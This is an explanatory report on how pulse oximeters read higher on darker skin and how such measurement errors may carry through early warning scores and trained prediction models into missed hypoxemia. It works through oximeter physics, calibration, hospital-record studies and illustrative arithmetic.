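# Vital signs as a source of racial bias in clinical prediction models

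## Vital signs, prediction models and the argument to be tested

Vital signs are basic measurements of how the body is functioning: heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and, in most hospitals now, blood oxygen saturation. Staff measure them repeatedly in nearly every inpatient. Hospitals use them in scores and machine learning models that estimate which patients are about to get worse. In recent years, researchers and regulators have worried that some of these measurements are less accurate for some racial groups than for others, and that these errors carry over into the models. Most of the concern is about the pulse oximeter, a fingertip clip that estimates blood oxygen and tends to read higher on darker skin.

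### Who takes the readings

Vital sign readings come from both people and machines. Wilson, Parker and colleagues (2025) describe the routine at a large Manchester hospital in *The completeness, accuracy and impact on alerts, of wearable vital signs monitoring*. On the ward, a nurse watches the patient breathe, measures blood pressure with an arm cuff and temperature with an ear thermometer, and uses a finger oximeter for both oxygen saturation and heart rate. Nurses take these readings every one to twelve hours. In intensive care, a bedside monitor continuously tracks heart rate through chest electrodes and oxygen saturation through a finger clip, and nurses verify and file the readings every hour.

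Nurses still measure breathing rate by eye in both places, and they may estimate it instead of counting. In the *ChroniSense National Early Warning Score Study* (2023), ward nurses were instructed to count breaths for a full 60 seconds, but most admitted that they estimated. A vital sign in a hospital database can therefore be anything from a continuous electronic trace to a nurse's estimate.

Hemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen, and oxygen saturation is the percentage of its carrying capacity in use. Two different numbers go by that name. SaO2 is the saturation that a laboratory measures in a sample of arterial blood, and SpO2 is a pulse oximeter's estimate of the same quantity from light passing through the skin. SaO2 is the reference value. *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024), a briefing from the US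 Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices, calls it the "gold standard".

SaO2 is the better measure, but it is impractical to obtain for everyone because the test, an arterial blood gas, means putting a needle into an artery. *The oxygen reserve index (ORI)* (2017) adds that the test gives only occasional snapshots, uses up blood, costs money and often comes back late. An oximeter is painless and gives a reading at once. On ordinary wards, oximeter readings far outnumber SaO2 readings. In *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues (2022) counted fewer than two SaO2 readings for every 1,000 patient days with oximetry in US veterans' hospitals.

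That scarcity affects nearly all the studies. Researchers can measure an oximeter's error only in patients who also had a blood gas reading taken at nearly the same time, and doctors order blood gases mostly for patients who already worry them.

### What counts as an error

Suppose a hospital does have a pile of paired readings. Subtract SaO2 from SpO2 in each pair and the result is the oximeter's error for that patient at that moment. The average of those errors in a group of patients is the measurement bias. Their scatter around the average, expressed as a standard deviation, is the precision (confusingly, a lower figure is better). Regulators combine the two into a single accuracy figure, ARMS, short for accuracy root mean square:

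ARMS = √(measurement bias² + precision²)

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommends an ARMS below 3 percentage points for ordinary finger clips. But very different devices can have the same ARMS. An oximeter with no measurement bias and a precision of 3.0 points has an ARMS of 3.0, and so does one that reads 2.4 points high on average with a precision of 1.8. If the errors follow a bell curve, the first reads too high about half the time and the second about nine times in ten, so the second makes most patients look healthier than they are.

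Even the second device does not necessarily lead to unequal treatment. If it read 2.4 points high for every kind of patient, staff could subtract 2.4 from each reading. But no single correction works for everyone when the error is group-dependent, meaning that its average or scatter differs between groups of patients.

Clinicians are most concerned about oximeters missing hypoxemia, which is low oxygen in the blood. In occult hypoxemia, which some papers call "hidden hypoxemia", SaO2 is low while SpO2 looks acceptable. Valbuena and colleagues define it as an SaO2 below 88% with an SpO2 of 92% or more, reasoning that a clinician who saw 92% would probably not increase the oxygen. Other studies use different cut-offs, so their rates are not always comparable. Measurement bias can cause missed cases, but an oximeter without it will still miss some if its readings scatter widely enough.

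### From a points score to a trained model

A clinical prediction model is any rule that turns a patient's data into an estimated risk. It needn't involve a computer. The simplest kind in wide use is the early warning score, a bedside sum of points for abnormal vital signs. Britain's National Health Service uses one called NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out in full. A nurse gives 0 to 3 points for each of six observations (the five vital signs plus level of consciousness), adds 2 if the patient is receiving extra oxygen, and totals them. These are the bands for oxygen:

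| Points | Scale 1: most patients (SpO2, %) | Scale 2: patients with a target of 88–92% (SpO2, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 or above | 88–92, or 93 and above on room air |
| 1 | 94–95 | 86–87, or 93–94 on extra oxygen |
| 2 | 92–93 | 84–85, or 95–96 on extra oxygen |
| 3 | 91 or below | 83 or below, or 97 and above on extra oxygen |

Scale 2 is for people whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide, usually because of chronic lung disease. Too much oxygen can harm them. Scale 1 is for everyone else.

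Suppose an alert patient on room air has a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute (2 points), an SpO2 of 95% (1), a systolic blood pressure of 118 (0), a pulse of 96 (1) and a temperature of 38.3°C (1). The total is 5. At 5, the Royal College of Physicians recommends an urgent review by a doctor or acute team nurse and observations at least hourly. At 4, a ward nurse decides whether anything needs to change, and the next observations can wait four to six hours. At 7, a critical care team comes. The score also affects how soon treatment must start for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a patient scoring 1 to 4, antibiotics can wait up to six hours while staff look for the cause, according to Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for clinicians.

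The College considered adding ethnicity to the score but left it out, along with gender and obesity, because it found no evidence that they significantly influenced earlier scores. Two patients with identical readings therefore get the same total, even if their actual blood oxygen differs.

Intensive care has its own scores. The SOFA score, which comes up most in this field, grades the failure of several organs and has a respiratory part based on oxygenation.

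The points in NEWS2 came partly from data and partly from discussion among clinicians. In a trained model, an algorithm sets the weights using the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Logistic regression, the simplest method, multiplies each reading by a fitted weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees, each a series of splits such as "SpO2 below 93?" followed by "pulse above 110?". None of these methods needs preset bands, and they can use far more than the latest reading. For instance, *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) used the average, lowest and highest values of vital signs, as well as their variability.

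Researchers need many records to train such models, and two public databases of US intensive care supply most of them. One, eICU, covers about 200,000 admissions to 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The other, MIMIC, comes from a hospital in Boston.

### Judging a model

A model usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the level that triggers an alert. The example below uses eight invented patients from two groups, with that level set at 0.50.

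| Patient | Group | Model's risk | Alert? | Got worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A | 0.58 | Yes | No |
| 3 | A | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | A | 0.20 | No | No |
| 5 | B | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | B | 0.48 | No | No |
| 7 | B | 0.45 | No | Yes |
| 8 | B | 0.10 | No | No |

Four patients got worse, and the model caught three of them. Its recall, usually called sensitivity in medical papers, is the share of true cases it catches, here 75%. Its false negative rate is the share it misses, here 25% (patient 7).

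The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who got worse above a random patient who didn't. It doesn't depend on the alert level. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With four patients of each kind, there are 16 possible pairs. The model ranks 13 of them correctly, so its AUC is 13/16, or 0.81.

Within each group in the table, the model orders three of four pairs correctly, so the AUC is 0.75 in both. But its recall is 100% in group A and 50% in group B, because every risk in group B is exactly 0.10 lower than its counterpart in group A. This uniform shift doesn't change the ranking within group B, so the AUC stays the same, but it moves patient 7 below the threshold. Readings that make one group look slightly healthier could lower recall in the same way, and a researcher who compared only AUCs would miss it.

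### Three things called bias

The word "bias" causes confusion in this literature because different fields use it differently. Engineers use it for the average error of a device, the measurement bias defined above, which does not imply that anyone has been wronged. People who build models often mean unequal performance, such as the gap in recall between groups A and B. In discussions of health care, it tends to mean unequal treatment, as when one of two patients with the same illness and the same numbers on the chart gets less care.

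Any of these can occur alone. A model can perform unequally even when every instrument is accurate. Velichkovska and colleagues recall a well-known case in which developers trained an algorithm to predict the cost of patients' care and used the prediction to identify who needed more care. If a hospital spends less on one group for the same degree of illness, such an algorithm will rate that group as healthier, even if the thermometers and oximeters are accurate. Clinicians can also treat patients unequally without using a model. So we can infer little about oximeters just from evidence that patients of one race get worse care, and we can't determine how patients were treated just from evidence about oximeters.

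### Recorded race and skin tone

The race or ethnicity recorded in a hospital database is a social category that somebody entered in a form. In the veterans' hospitals that Valbuena and colleagues studied, the entries came from various administrative processes, including asking the patient. Some studies count Hispanic as a group alongside Black and White, while others record it separately, so a patient can be both Hispanic and Black.

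Skin tone is a physical property, and there are several ways to grade it. The Fitzpatrick scale, common in older oximeter tests, has six types, and a dermatologist devised it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. The Monk scale has ten shades, and an observer picks the closest match. For a measurement that doesn't rest on anyone's eye, researchers use an instrument such as a spectrophotometer, which records the light that skin reflects, and calculate the individual typology angle (ITA):

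ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is the lightness of the skin, and b* is its position between blue and yellow. With b* at 15, a lightness of 65 gives an angle of 45 degrees, classed as light skin, and a lightness of 35 gives minus 45 degrees, classed as dark. The body site also matters, since skin color can differ a good deal between one person's arm and fingertip.

A light-based device cannot detect a patient's race. If pigment disturbs its readings, the variable to study is skin tone, for which the FDA calls race an "inaccurate proxy". *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* (2025) notes that skin tone varies widely among people whom a form would label Black or Asian Indian.

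Researchers still use race as a proxy for skin tone, mostly because it is already in the records. Hospitals do not routinely measure skin tone, and researchers studying old records cannot measure it afterwards. Valbuena and colleagues had about 30,000 paired readings labelled by race, whereas *Skin tone and clinical dataset from a prospective trial* (2026), an effort to supply the missing data, links careful skin measurements at 16 places on the body to hospital records for 128 patients.

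Using race as a proxy for skin tone can mislead in either direction. Grouping by race puts people of quite different skin tones together, which tends to hide part of any effect of pigment. It can also exaggerate the effect, since racial groups may differ in their illnesses, the hospitals that treat them and the oximeters used on them. But when the question is whether Black patients get worse care than White patients, race is itself the variable of interest.

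### The argument in four premises

With the terms in place, the case that vital signs are a source of racial bias in prediction models comes down to four claims:

1. Readings err differently between groups of patients.
2. Models trained on those readings, or run on them, inherit the difference.
3. Clinical decisions change as a result.
4. Patients in one group are worse off because of it.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, though people often argue as if proving the first proved the last. An oximeter might read 99% in a patient whose true saturation is 97%, but both values earn zero points on Scale 1 of NEWS2, so the error doesn't change the score. A model might underestimate the risk for a patient who looks very ill, and the nurse still calls a doctor. (The College tells staff that their concern should always override the score.) A decision can also change without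 affecting the outcome, as when a review comes an hour late for a patient who would have recovered anyway.

A difference in deaths between groups is consistent with all four premises but does not establish them. Patients in one group may well die more often for reasons unrelated to a reading, including the hospital they went to and how ill they were on arrival, so the difference could arise even if the oximeter were perfectly accurate.

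## How a pulse oximeter works and why skin pigment can shift its reading

A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen from the color of blood. Hemoglobin that carries oxygen is bright red and lets most red light through, while hemoglobin without oxygen is darker and absorbs much more of it. The usual fingertip clip has two light-emitting diodes (LEDs) on one side of the finger and a light detector on the other. One LED emits red light at a wavelength of about 660 nanometers (nm), and the other emits infrared light, usually at about 940 nm. According to figures used in *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions* (Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou, 2024), blood without oxygen absorbs about eleven times as much red light as fully oxygenated blood. Oxygenated blood absorbs more infrared light, about one and a half times as much as blood without oxygen.

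### From light to a percentage

Skin, bone, fat and veins absorb most of the light, but the oxygen level in the arteries can't be determined from that absorption. The oximeter therefore uses the pulse. As Ruberry explains in *Pulse oximetry*, each heartbeat briefly adds arterial blood to the finger, so the light reaching the detector dips. Engineers call the size of the dip AC and the steady level DC, after alternating and direct current. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* (Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues, 2023) puts the pulsing part at only 2 to 5% of the total absorption.

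The oximeter divides AC by DC for each color, then divides the red result by the infrared one. This gives the "ratio of ratios", R:

R = (AC red / DC red) / (AC infrared / DC infrared)

When blood oxygen falls, arterial blood absorbs more red light, so the dip in red light with each pulse deepens and R rises. The device converts R into a percentage using a stored calibration curve. One widely used version is SpO2 = 110 − 25R.

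Suppose the steady red signal is 1,000 units and dips by 12 with each beat, or 1.2%. The steady infrared signal is 2,000 units and dips by 40, or 2.0%. R is then 1.2/2.0 = 0.60, and the oximeter displays 110 − 25 × 0.60 = 95%. On this curve, a drop of 0.04 in R raises the reading by one percentage point.

Manufacturers can't derive the curve from hemoglobin's absorption alone, because scattering in tissue makes red and infrared light travel different distances through the finger. If the distances were equal, the absorption figures above would make an R of 0.60 correspond to a saturation of about 85%, ten points below what the curve gives. Manufacturers therefore find the curve by experiment and assume that the ratio of the two distances is the same in everyone.

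### Why melanin ought to cancel out

Melanin, the main pigment in skin, lies in the outer layer and doesn't pulse. If the finger in the example had enough extra melanin to block half the red light and a fifth of the infrared, the steady red signal would fall to 500 and its dip to 6, while the steady infrared signal would fall to 1,600 and its dip to 32. The dips would still be 1.2% and 2.0% of their steady signals, so R would still be 0.60 and the oximeter would still display 95%.

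*Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review of 44 studies, describes this as the traditional understanding of why skin pigment shouldn't matter. Yet most of those studies found that oximeters read too high in people with darker skin. The arithmetic is correct if we assume that melanin dims all the light from a lamp by the same fraction and does nothing else, but researchers have proposed several ways that assumption could fail.

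### The spread of the lamp's wavelengths

An LED sold as "660 nm" emits a band of wavelengths around 660, typically 20 to 50 nm wide at half its peak brightness. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly than the longer ones. The red light that gets through therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength, which hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less strongly. The dip in the red signal shrinks, R falls and the reading rises. The infrared signal hardly changes because hemoglobin's absorption varies little across those wavelengths. This theory predicts that the error should grow as saturation drops, because the blood then contains more hemoglobin without oxygen to mismeasure.

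Blaney and Fantini (2026), in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, used a simulation to test whether the spread of wavelengths in a light source could cause the error. The calibration curve changed with the amount of melanin when the source was an LED, but not when it was a laser, which emits almost a single wavelength. The laser result follows from the model's assumptions, because the model treats pigmented skin as a filter on the surface of the finger, and the effect of such a filter must cancel out when each lamp emits only one wavelength. The simulation shows that the spread of wavelengths is enough to produce an error in the observed direction. Its main examples use a 50 nm band, which is at the top of the usual range, and the error shrinks with narrower bands.

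Blaney and Fantini describe a 2024 experiment by Bierman and colleagues on 31 people, in which R differed between LEDs and single-wavelength sources, and the difference was larger in people with more melanin. In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) first pumped human blood through an artificial finger. They put a glass slide between the finger and the sensor, either clear or coated with a nail polish that, like melanin, absorbs shorter wavelengths more. The polish shifted the center wavelength of the red LED's light by about 7 nm. It made an LED oximeter read too high, with larger errors at lower saturations, but did not change a laser oximeter's readings.

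They then compared two commercial LED oximeters with laser prototypes on nine volunteers with very dark skin and nine with very light skin, lowering their oxygen in steps. All figures are in percentage points:

| Oximeter | Measurement bias, dark skin | Measurement bias, light skin | ARMS, dark skin | ARMS, light skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | 3.07 | 2.27 | 4.10 | 3.42 |
| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | 3.25 | 1.03 | 3.96 | 2.33 |
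| Prototype (laser) | 0.26 | −0.01 | 1.67 | 2.08 |

The gap between the groups was 2.2 points on one LED device, 0.8 on the other and 0.3 on the laser prototype. This fits the theory, but the study had only 18 people, and four of its five authors worked for the company that owns the prototype. The two LED devices also differed, so the brand of oximeter matters as well as the type of light source.

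### Scattering and the path of the light

Pigment may also change the path light takes through the finger. If melanin absorbs some of the light that would have reached deeper blood vessels, or scatters it differently, the ratio of red to infrared path lengths varies between people, and a single calibration curve can't be accurate for everyone.

The main support for this comes from simulation. Al-Halawani and colleagues simulated individual particles of light passing through a model finger at exactly 660 and 940 nm, so the spread of wavelengths played no part. They still got different calibration curves for light, moderate and dark skin. At true saturations of 86 to 92%, applying the standard curve to the simulated R values gave readings that were on average 1.7 percentage points too high for light skin and 9.3 for dark skin. The error for dark skin is far larger than is typical in patients,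 which the researchers attribute to simplifications in the model. Blaney and Fantini suggest that one of these, the assumption that half of the extra blood in each pulse is in the veins, may be responsible.

*Quantitative evaluation of skin pigmentation effects on photoplethysmography using vascular finger phantoms* offers some physical evidence from artificial fingers. With more pigment, the dip in light at each pulse was a smaller share of the steady light. That share would not have changed if the pigment had simply filtered light at the surface. The paper attributes the drop to light penetrating less deeply and meeting less pulsing blood.

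*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pigment affects the signal, using two pigs of a breed with both dark and pale patches of skin. The researchers put sensors on both kinds of patch and lowered the pigs' oxygen saturation from 100% to about 70%. As oxygen fell, the red signal responded less on the dark patches, while the infrared signal was largely unaffected. Dark and pale patches on the same animal received the same arterial blood, so differences in illness can't explain the result. But the sensors used LEDs, which emit a range of wavelengths, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that range from the effect of scattering. The sensors also measured reflected light, whereas a finger clip measures light that has passed through the finger.

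### Weak signals

Melanin reduces the amount of light that reaches the detector, especially red light, so random electrical noise is larger relative to the pulse signal. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction (2022)* argues that research has focused on the average error in readings and neglected this effect on their scatter. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) suggest that slight movements of the clip also add scatter, because melanin sits in uneven clumps and the light then passes through a different amount of it.

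Martin and colleagues' review describes a study of 295 emergency patients in which the signal was unstable in 32% of those with dark skin and 11% of those with light or intermediate skin, but measurement bias and precision did not differ between the groups. Noise alone gives no obvious reason for readings to err upward, so it is more likely to explain scatter than a consistent overestimate. It is also uncertain whether readings scatter more in people with dark skin. Pologe and colleagues found no more scatter in the darker volunteers' readings on any of the devices they tested, but they had excluded readings taken when the pulse signal was weak.

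These explanations are compatible, and the effects may add up. The spread of wavelengths has the best support because it is the only one researchers have tested on people by changing the lamp and keeping the skin the same. Even Blaney and Fantini expect that lasers would not remove every effect of melanin, including the weaker signal.

### Calibration on healthy volunteers

To build a calibration curve, researchers need pairs of R and SaO2 over a wide range of saturations. They collect these pairs by briefly lowering the oxygen levels of healthy volunteers. Each volunteer has a thin tube in a wrist artery and breathes air with more and more nitrogen, so that saturation falls in steps. At each step, the researchers record the oximeter's signal and draw blood for a laboratory to measure SaO2. They then check the finished device in a similar session with different volunteers.

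Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the volunteers usually have light skin. Suppose that at a true saturation of 85%, R averages 1.00 in light-skinned volunteers and 0.90 in dark-skinned volunteers. With a mix of 85 to 15, the overall average is 0.985, and the curve will assign a saturation of 85% to roughly that value. The oximeter will then read 84.6% for a typical light-skinned person and 87.1% for a typical dark-skinned person.

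Recruiting equal numbers of light- and dark-skinned volunteers would move the average R to 0.95 and the two readings to 83.8% and 86.3%, but the gap between them would still be 2.5 points. A more diverse sample spreads the error more evenly, but can't remove it while a single curve is used for two different relationships between R and SaO2. Benner and colleagues likewise argue that a curve built mostly on dark-skinned volunteers would read too low in people with light skin.

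The problem is worse at low saturations. The tests normally cover 70 to 100%, and the FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) includes a sample warning that accuracy is not typically verified below 70%. Any reading below 70% extends the calibration curve beyond its data. Within the tested range, if two of ten volunteers have dark skin, all the curve's data on dark skin at 75% saturation come from those two people. Pigment also seems to matter most at low saturations. In one set of laboratory tests in Martin and colleagues' review, the average overestimate in dark-skinned volunteers was 0.2 percentage points at saturations above 90% and 2.0 points between 70 and 80%.

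### Circulation, movement and illness

Another drawback of using healthy volunteers is that they lie still and have good circulation. Patients may shiver, or they may have cold hands and low blood pressure, which reduce the blood pulsing through the finger and leave less signal to measure. The FDA's list of things that can affect accuracy also has nail polish, smoking, anemia (including sickle cell disease) and abnormal forms of hemoglobin. Some factors shift readings in a particular direction, such as pulsing veins, which can make them falsely low.

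This matters for comparisons between racial groups mainly because the groups often aren't equally ill. Bickler and Tremper (2022), commenting on a study of surgical patients by Burnett and colleagues, note that the Black patients were older on average (62 against 52) and had more kidney disease. The study did not control for circulation, movement, abnormal hemoglobin or badly timed blood samples. Illness could therefore explain part of a racial difference in such data.

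Adjusting for illness doesn't fully solve the problem, because illness and pigment can interact. Poor circulation weakens the pulse signal, and melanin weakens it further. Pologe and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 146 volunteers in which darker skin was associated with higher readings and low blood flow appeared to make the effect worse. An oximeter could therefore perform well on a healthy dark-skinned volunteer but badly on a patient in shock with the same skin tone.

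### How one accuracy figure can hide a difference

Because ARMS combines measurement bias and precision, two groups of patients can share an ARMS on the same oximeter, just as two devices can, and still get quite different readings:

| Group | Measurement bias | Precision | ARMS | Chance of reading 92% or more when SaO2 is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.5 | √(0 + 6.25) = 2.5 | 21% |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5 | 50% |

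The last column assumes that errors follow a bell curve. On Scale 1 of NEWS2, a patient at 90% should get 3 points for oxygen. Because of oximeter errors, about a fifth of such patients in group A and half of those in group B would get too few points.

In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip oximeters on 903 intensive care patients in England. All five read higher on darker skin, but ARMS, the root-mean-square error, showed no consistent pattern across skin tones because it mostly reflected the scatter in the readings. The oximeters also tended to read too low at high saturations, so the small upward shift on darker skin sometimes made them more accurate.

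Whether an oximeter meets the accuracy limit also depends on the mix of people tested. Across all 18 of Pologe and colleagues' volunteers, half of them dark-skinned, the Medtronic oximeter had an ARMS of 3.24, above the FDA's limit of 3. If only 15% of the readings had come from the dark-skinned group, with the same errors in each group, the ARMS would have been about 2.6, within the limit.

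## How large the difference is and how much low oxygen goes unnoticed

Tests on healthy volunteers help explain why an oximeter would read higher on darker skin, but they don't show how large the error is in sick patients or how often it causes hospital staff to miss low oxygen. Most of the evidence on those questions comes from old hospital records.

### What researchers found in hospital records

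In late 2020, Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the study that drew wide attention to the problem. They compared oximeter readings with blood gases from 1,609 patients on extra oxygen. When the oximeter read between 92 and 96%, SaO2 was below 88% in 88 of 749 readings in Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 in White patients (3.6%). Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation barely changed the figures. In intensive care records from 178 hospitals in the eICU database, the rates were higher, at 17.0% for Black patients and 6.2% for White patients, but the ratio was about the same.

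Valbuena and colleagues studied general wards in veterans' hospitals, where patients are less ill and most get no extra oxygen. Among readings of 92% or more, SaO2 was below 88% in 19.6% of those from Black patients and 15.6% of those from White patients. Adjusting for age, sex and illness left the gap at 4.0 percentage points. The ratio is about 1.3 to 1, much smaller than the threefold difference in Michigan, though the two teams counted different ranges of readings.

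An oximeter reading that matches a blood gas is less reassuring about later readings that day in Black patients than in White patients. Valbuena and colleagues studied about 3,000 patient days with two pairs of oximeter and blood gas readings. When the first pair showed no occult hypoxemia, the second pair did in 2.5% of cases in White patients and 6.5% in Black patients. The error also changed more between the two pairs in Black patients, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points against 4.1 in White patients, so subtracting an earlier error from a later reading won't reliably correct it.

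### Problems with the records

Both studies had to use recorded race in place of skin tone, which can hide part of the effect of pigment or exaggerate it. All 18 studies of past records in the systematic review by Martin and colleagues have the same limitation.

Timing is another worry, because both studies accepted pairs up to 10 minutes apart and a sick patient's oxygen can change a lot in that time. Valbuena and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with pairs no more than 5 minutes apart, and then no more than 2. The adjusted gap was 3.7 points with the 5-minute limit and 4.6 points with the 2-minute limit, so delay doesn't seem to explain the racial difference.

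Delay and other faults in the records may still inflate the totals for everyone. The scatter of the veterans' readings was 6.6 points in White patients and 7.3 in Black patients. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* (Shi, Goodall and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies whose measurements were mostly planned in advance and found a scatter of about 1.5 points. Oximeters alone are unlikely to account for such a difference. Loose clips, mistyped values and blood drawn from a vein by mistake probably contribute, and each can produce a pair of readings that looks like occult hypoxemia.

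Selective testing is the hardest problem. If doctors order a blood gas when they distrust a reading, occult hypoxemia will be more common among tested patients than on the ward as a whole. Valbuena and colleagues estimated that Black patients had 573,000 extra instances of occult hypoxemia over the seven years of the study. That estimate could be far off, because they applied the rate in tested patients to some 54 million readings, nearly all of which had no matching blood gas.

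It's harder to see how selective testing would create the gap between races. As Valbuena and colleagues point out, doctors would have to be better at spotting occult hypoxemia in Black patients than in White patients while testing Black patients less often. The medians also suggest that the gap comes from the oximeter. Median SaO2 was nearly the same in Black patients (94.3%) and White patients (94.0%), but median SpO2 was 97% in Black patients and 95% in White patients.

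### Measuring the skin

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by deciding in advance what to measure and when, as Martin and colleagues did in EXAKT, their 2026 study of five fingertip oximeters. All 903 patients were on ventilators in English intensive care units and had a tube in an artery for routine blood tests. Just before a test, staff put two of the oximeters on fingers of the same hand, waited for the readings to settle, wrote them down and drew the blood at once. That gave 11,018 pairs. The researchers deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin and measured skin tone on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer.

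For the same SaO2, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on a typical dark-skinned patient than on a typical light-skinned one, depending on the device. The effect on missed cases was much larger. England's health service had given these oximeters to Covid patients at home, with advice to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. The researchers counted how often patients whose SaO2 was 92% or less got a reading above 94%, which meant that someone following the advice would not have sought help. Across the five devices, this happened in 1.2 to 26.9% of readings on light skin and 7.6 to 62.2% on dark skin. The rate of these false negatives was 2.3 to 7.1 times as high for dark-skinned patients.

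### How one point can quadruple the misses

The arithmetic is easier to see with an invented oximeter. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a scatter of 1.5 points, that it has no measurement bias on light skin, and that it reads 1 point high on dark skin. Ignoring rounding, these are the chances of a wrong signal:

| True SaO2 | Wrong signal | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | Reads above 94%, so a case goes unnoticed | 2.3% | 9.1% |
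| 91% | Reads above 92%, so a case goes unnoticed | 25% | 50% |
| 95% | Reads 94% or below, a false alarm | 25% | 9.1% |

An oximeter has to read more than 3 points too high, or two standard deviations, to show above 94% on a light-skinned patient whose true oxygen saturation is 91%, and errors that large are rare. On a dark-skinned patient at the same saturation, the typical reading is already 92%, so a further error of just over 2 points is enough. Errors of that size are much more common, so low oxygen is missed four times as often. With the cut-off at 92%, the same 1-point shift only doubles the misses, because errors large enough to cross that line are common even on light skin.

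Now suppose the oximeter reads one more point too high on everyone. The chance of reading above 94% rises to 9% on light skin and 25% on dark skin. The ratio falls from 4 to under 3, but the gap grows from 7 percentage points to 16. Similarly, the oximeter with the most misses in EXAKT, 62.2% on dark skin and 26.9% on light, had the smallest ratio. The ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to which device is safest.

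The last row of the table has the opposite pattern. An upward shift causes fewer false alarms, and false positive rates did fall with darker skin in EXAKT. This has some value because a false alarm can lead to oxygen a patient doesn't need. Martin and colleagues argue that their results undermine the "simplistic view" that oximeters just work worse on darker skin. Part of what they found is that darker skin is associated with fewer false alarms but more missed cases, which are usually the greater danger.

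The difference may not be only a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, however. A uniform shift in the readings would leave the AUC unchanged, but in EXAKT the AUC tended to fall as skin got darker, and in the Michigan data it was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. The AUC could be lower because more of the patients had oxygen levels close to the cut-off, because the error grows as oxygen falls, or because the readings scatter more.

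A study of patients on ventilators at Vanderbilt University suggests that pulse oximeter errors are more scattered in Black patients, with readings both too high and too low. Seitz, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pulse Oximetry and Race in Critically Ill Adults*, checked for too little oxygen (SaO2 below 88%) and too much (a high oxygen pressure in arterial blood). According to VUMC News' *Skin pigment affects oxygen monitor* (2022), among patients with readings of 92 to 96%, low oxygen was three times as common in Black patients as in White patients, and excess oxygen was twice as common. If the oximeters had only read too high for Black patients, excess oxygen at a given reading should have been rarer in them than in White patients.

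### Counting occult hypoxemia

Martin and colleagues' review identified at least five definitions of occult hypoxemia in the studies of hospital records. The differences matter more than they might seem to:

| Study | SaO2 is low | SpO2 looks acceptable | Counted as a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding and colleagues | Below 88% | 92–96% | Readings of 92–96% |
| Valbuena and colleagues | Below 88% | 92% or more | Readings of 92% or more |
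| EXAKT, occult hypoxemia | Below 88% | Above 92% | Cases with SaO2 below 88% |
| EXAKT, false negatives | 92% or less | Above 94%, or above 92% | Cases with SaO2 of 92% or less |

In their meta-analysis, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024) accepted an even looser definition, an SaO2 of 88% or less with any oximeter reading above 88%. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 87% and the oximeter has a scatter of 3 points. It will read above 88% about 37% of the time with no measurement bias, and 50% of the time with a bias of 1 point. For readings above 92%, the figures are 4.8% and 9.1%. The stricter definition therefore yields far fewer cases, but the ratio of the rate with bias to the rate without it is 1.9 instead of 1.4. Two teams using these different definitions could report quite different disparities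 from the same patients and oximeters.

The Michigan and veterans' studies both started from acceptable-looking readings and counted how many came from patients whose oxygen was actually low. This share, the rate of occult hypoxemia, depends on how common low oxygen is in each group as well as on the oximeter. For example, an oximeter might miss 30% of low cases in each of two groups of 1,000 patients and never give a false alarm. If 50 patients in the first group have low oxygen, the oximeter misses 15 of them, and 1.6% of the acceptable-looking readings are wrong. If 100 patients in the second group have low oxygen, it misses 30, and 3.2% are wrong. The second group's rate is about twice the first's even though the oximeter works equally well in both.

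Starting from patients who truly have low oxygen, as EXAKT did, avoids this, but there may be few such patients. EXAKT had so few samples with an SaO2 below 88% that its estimates of occult hypoxemia are imprecise, although they tended to rise with darker skin. Its false negative rates are based on many more samples, because they include all those at 92% or less.

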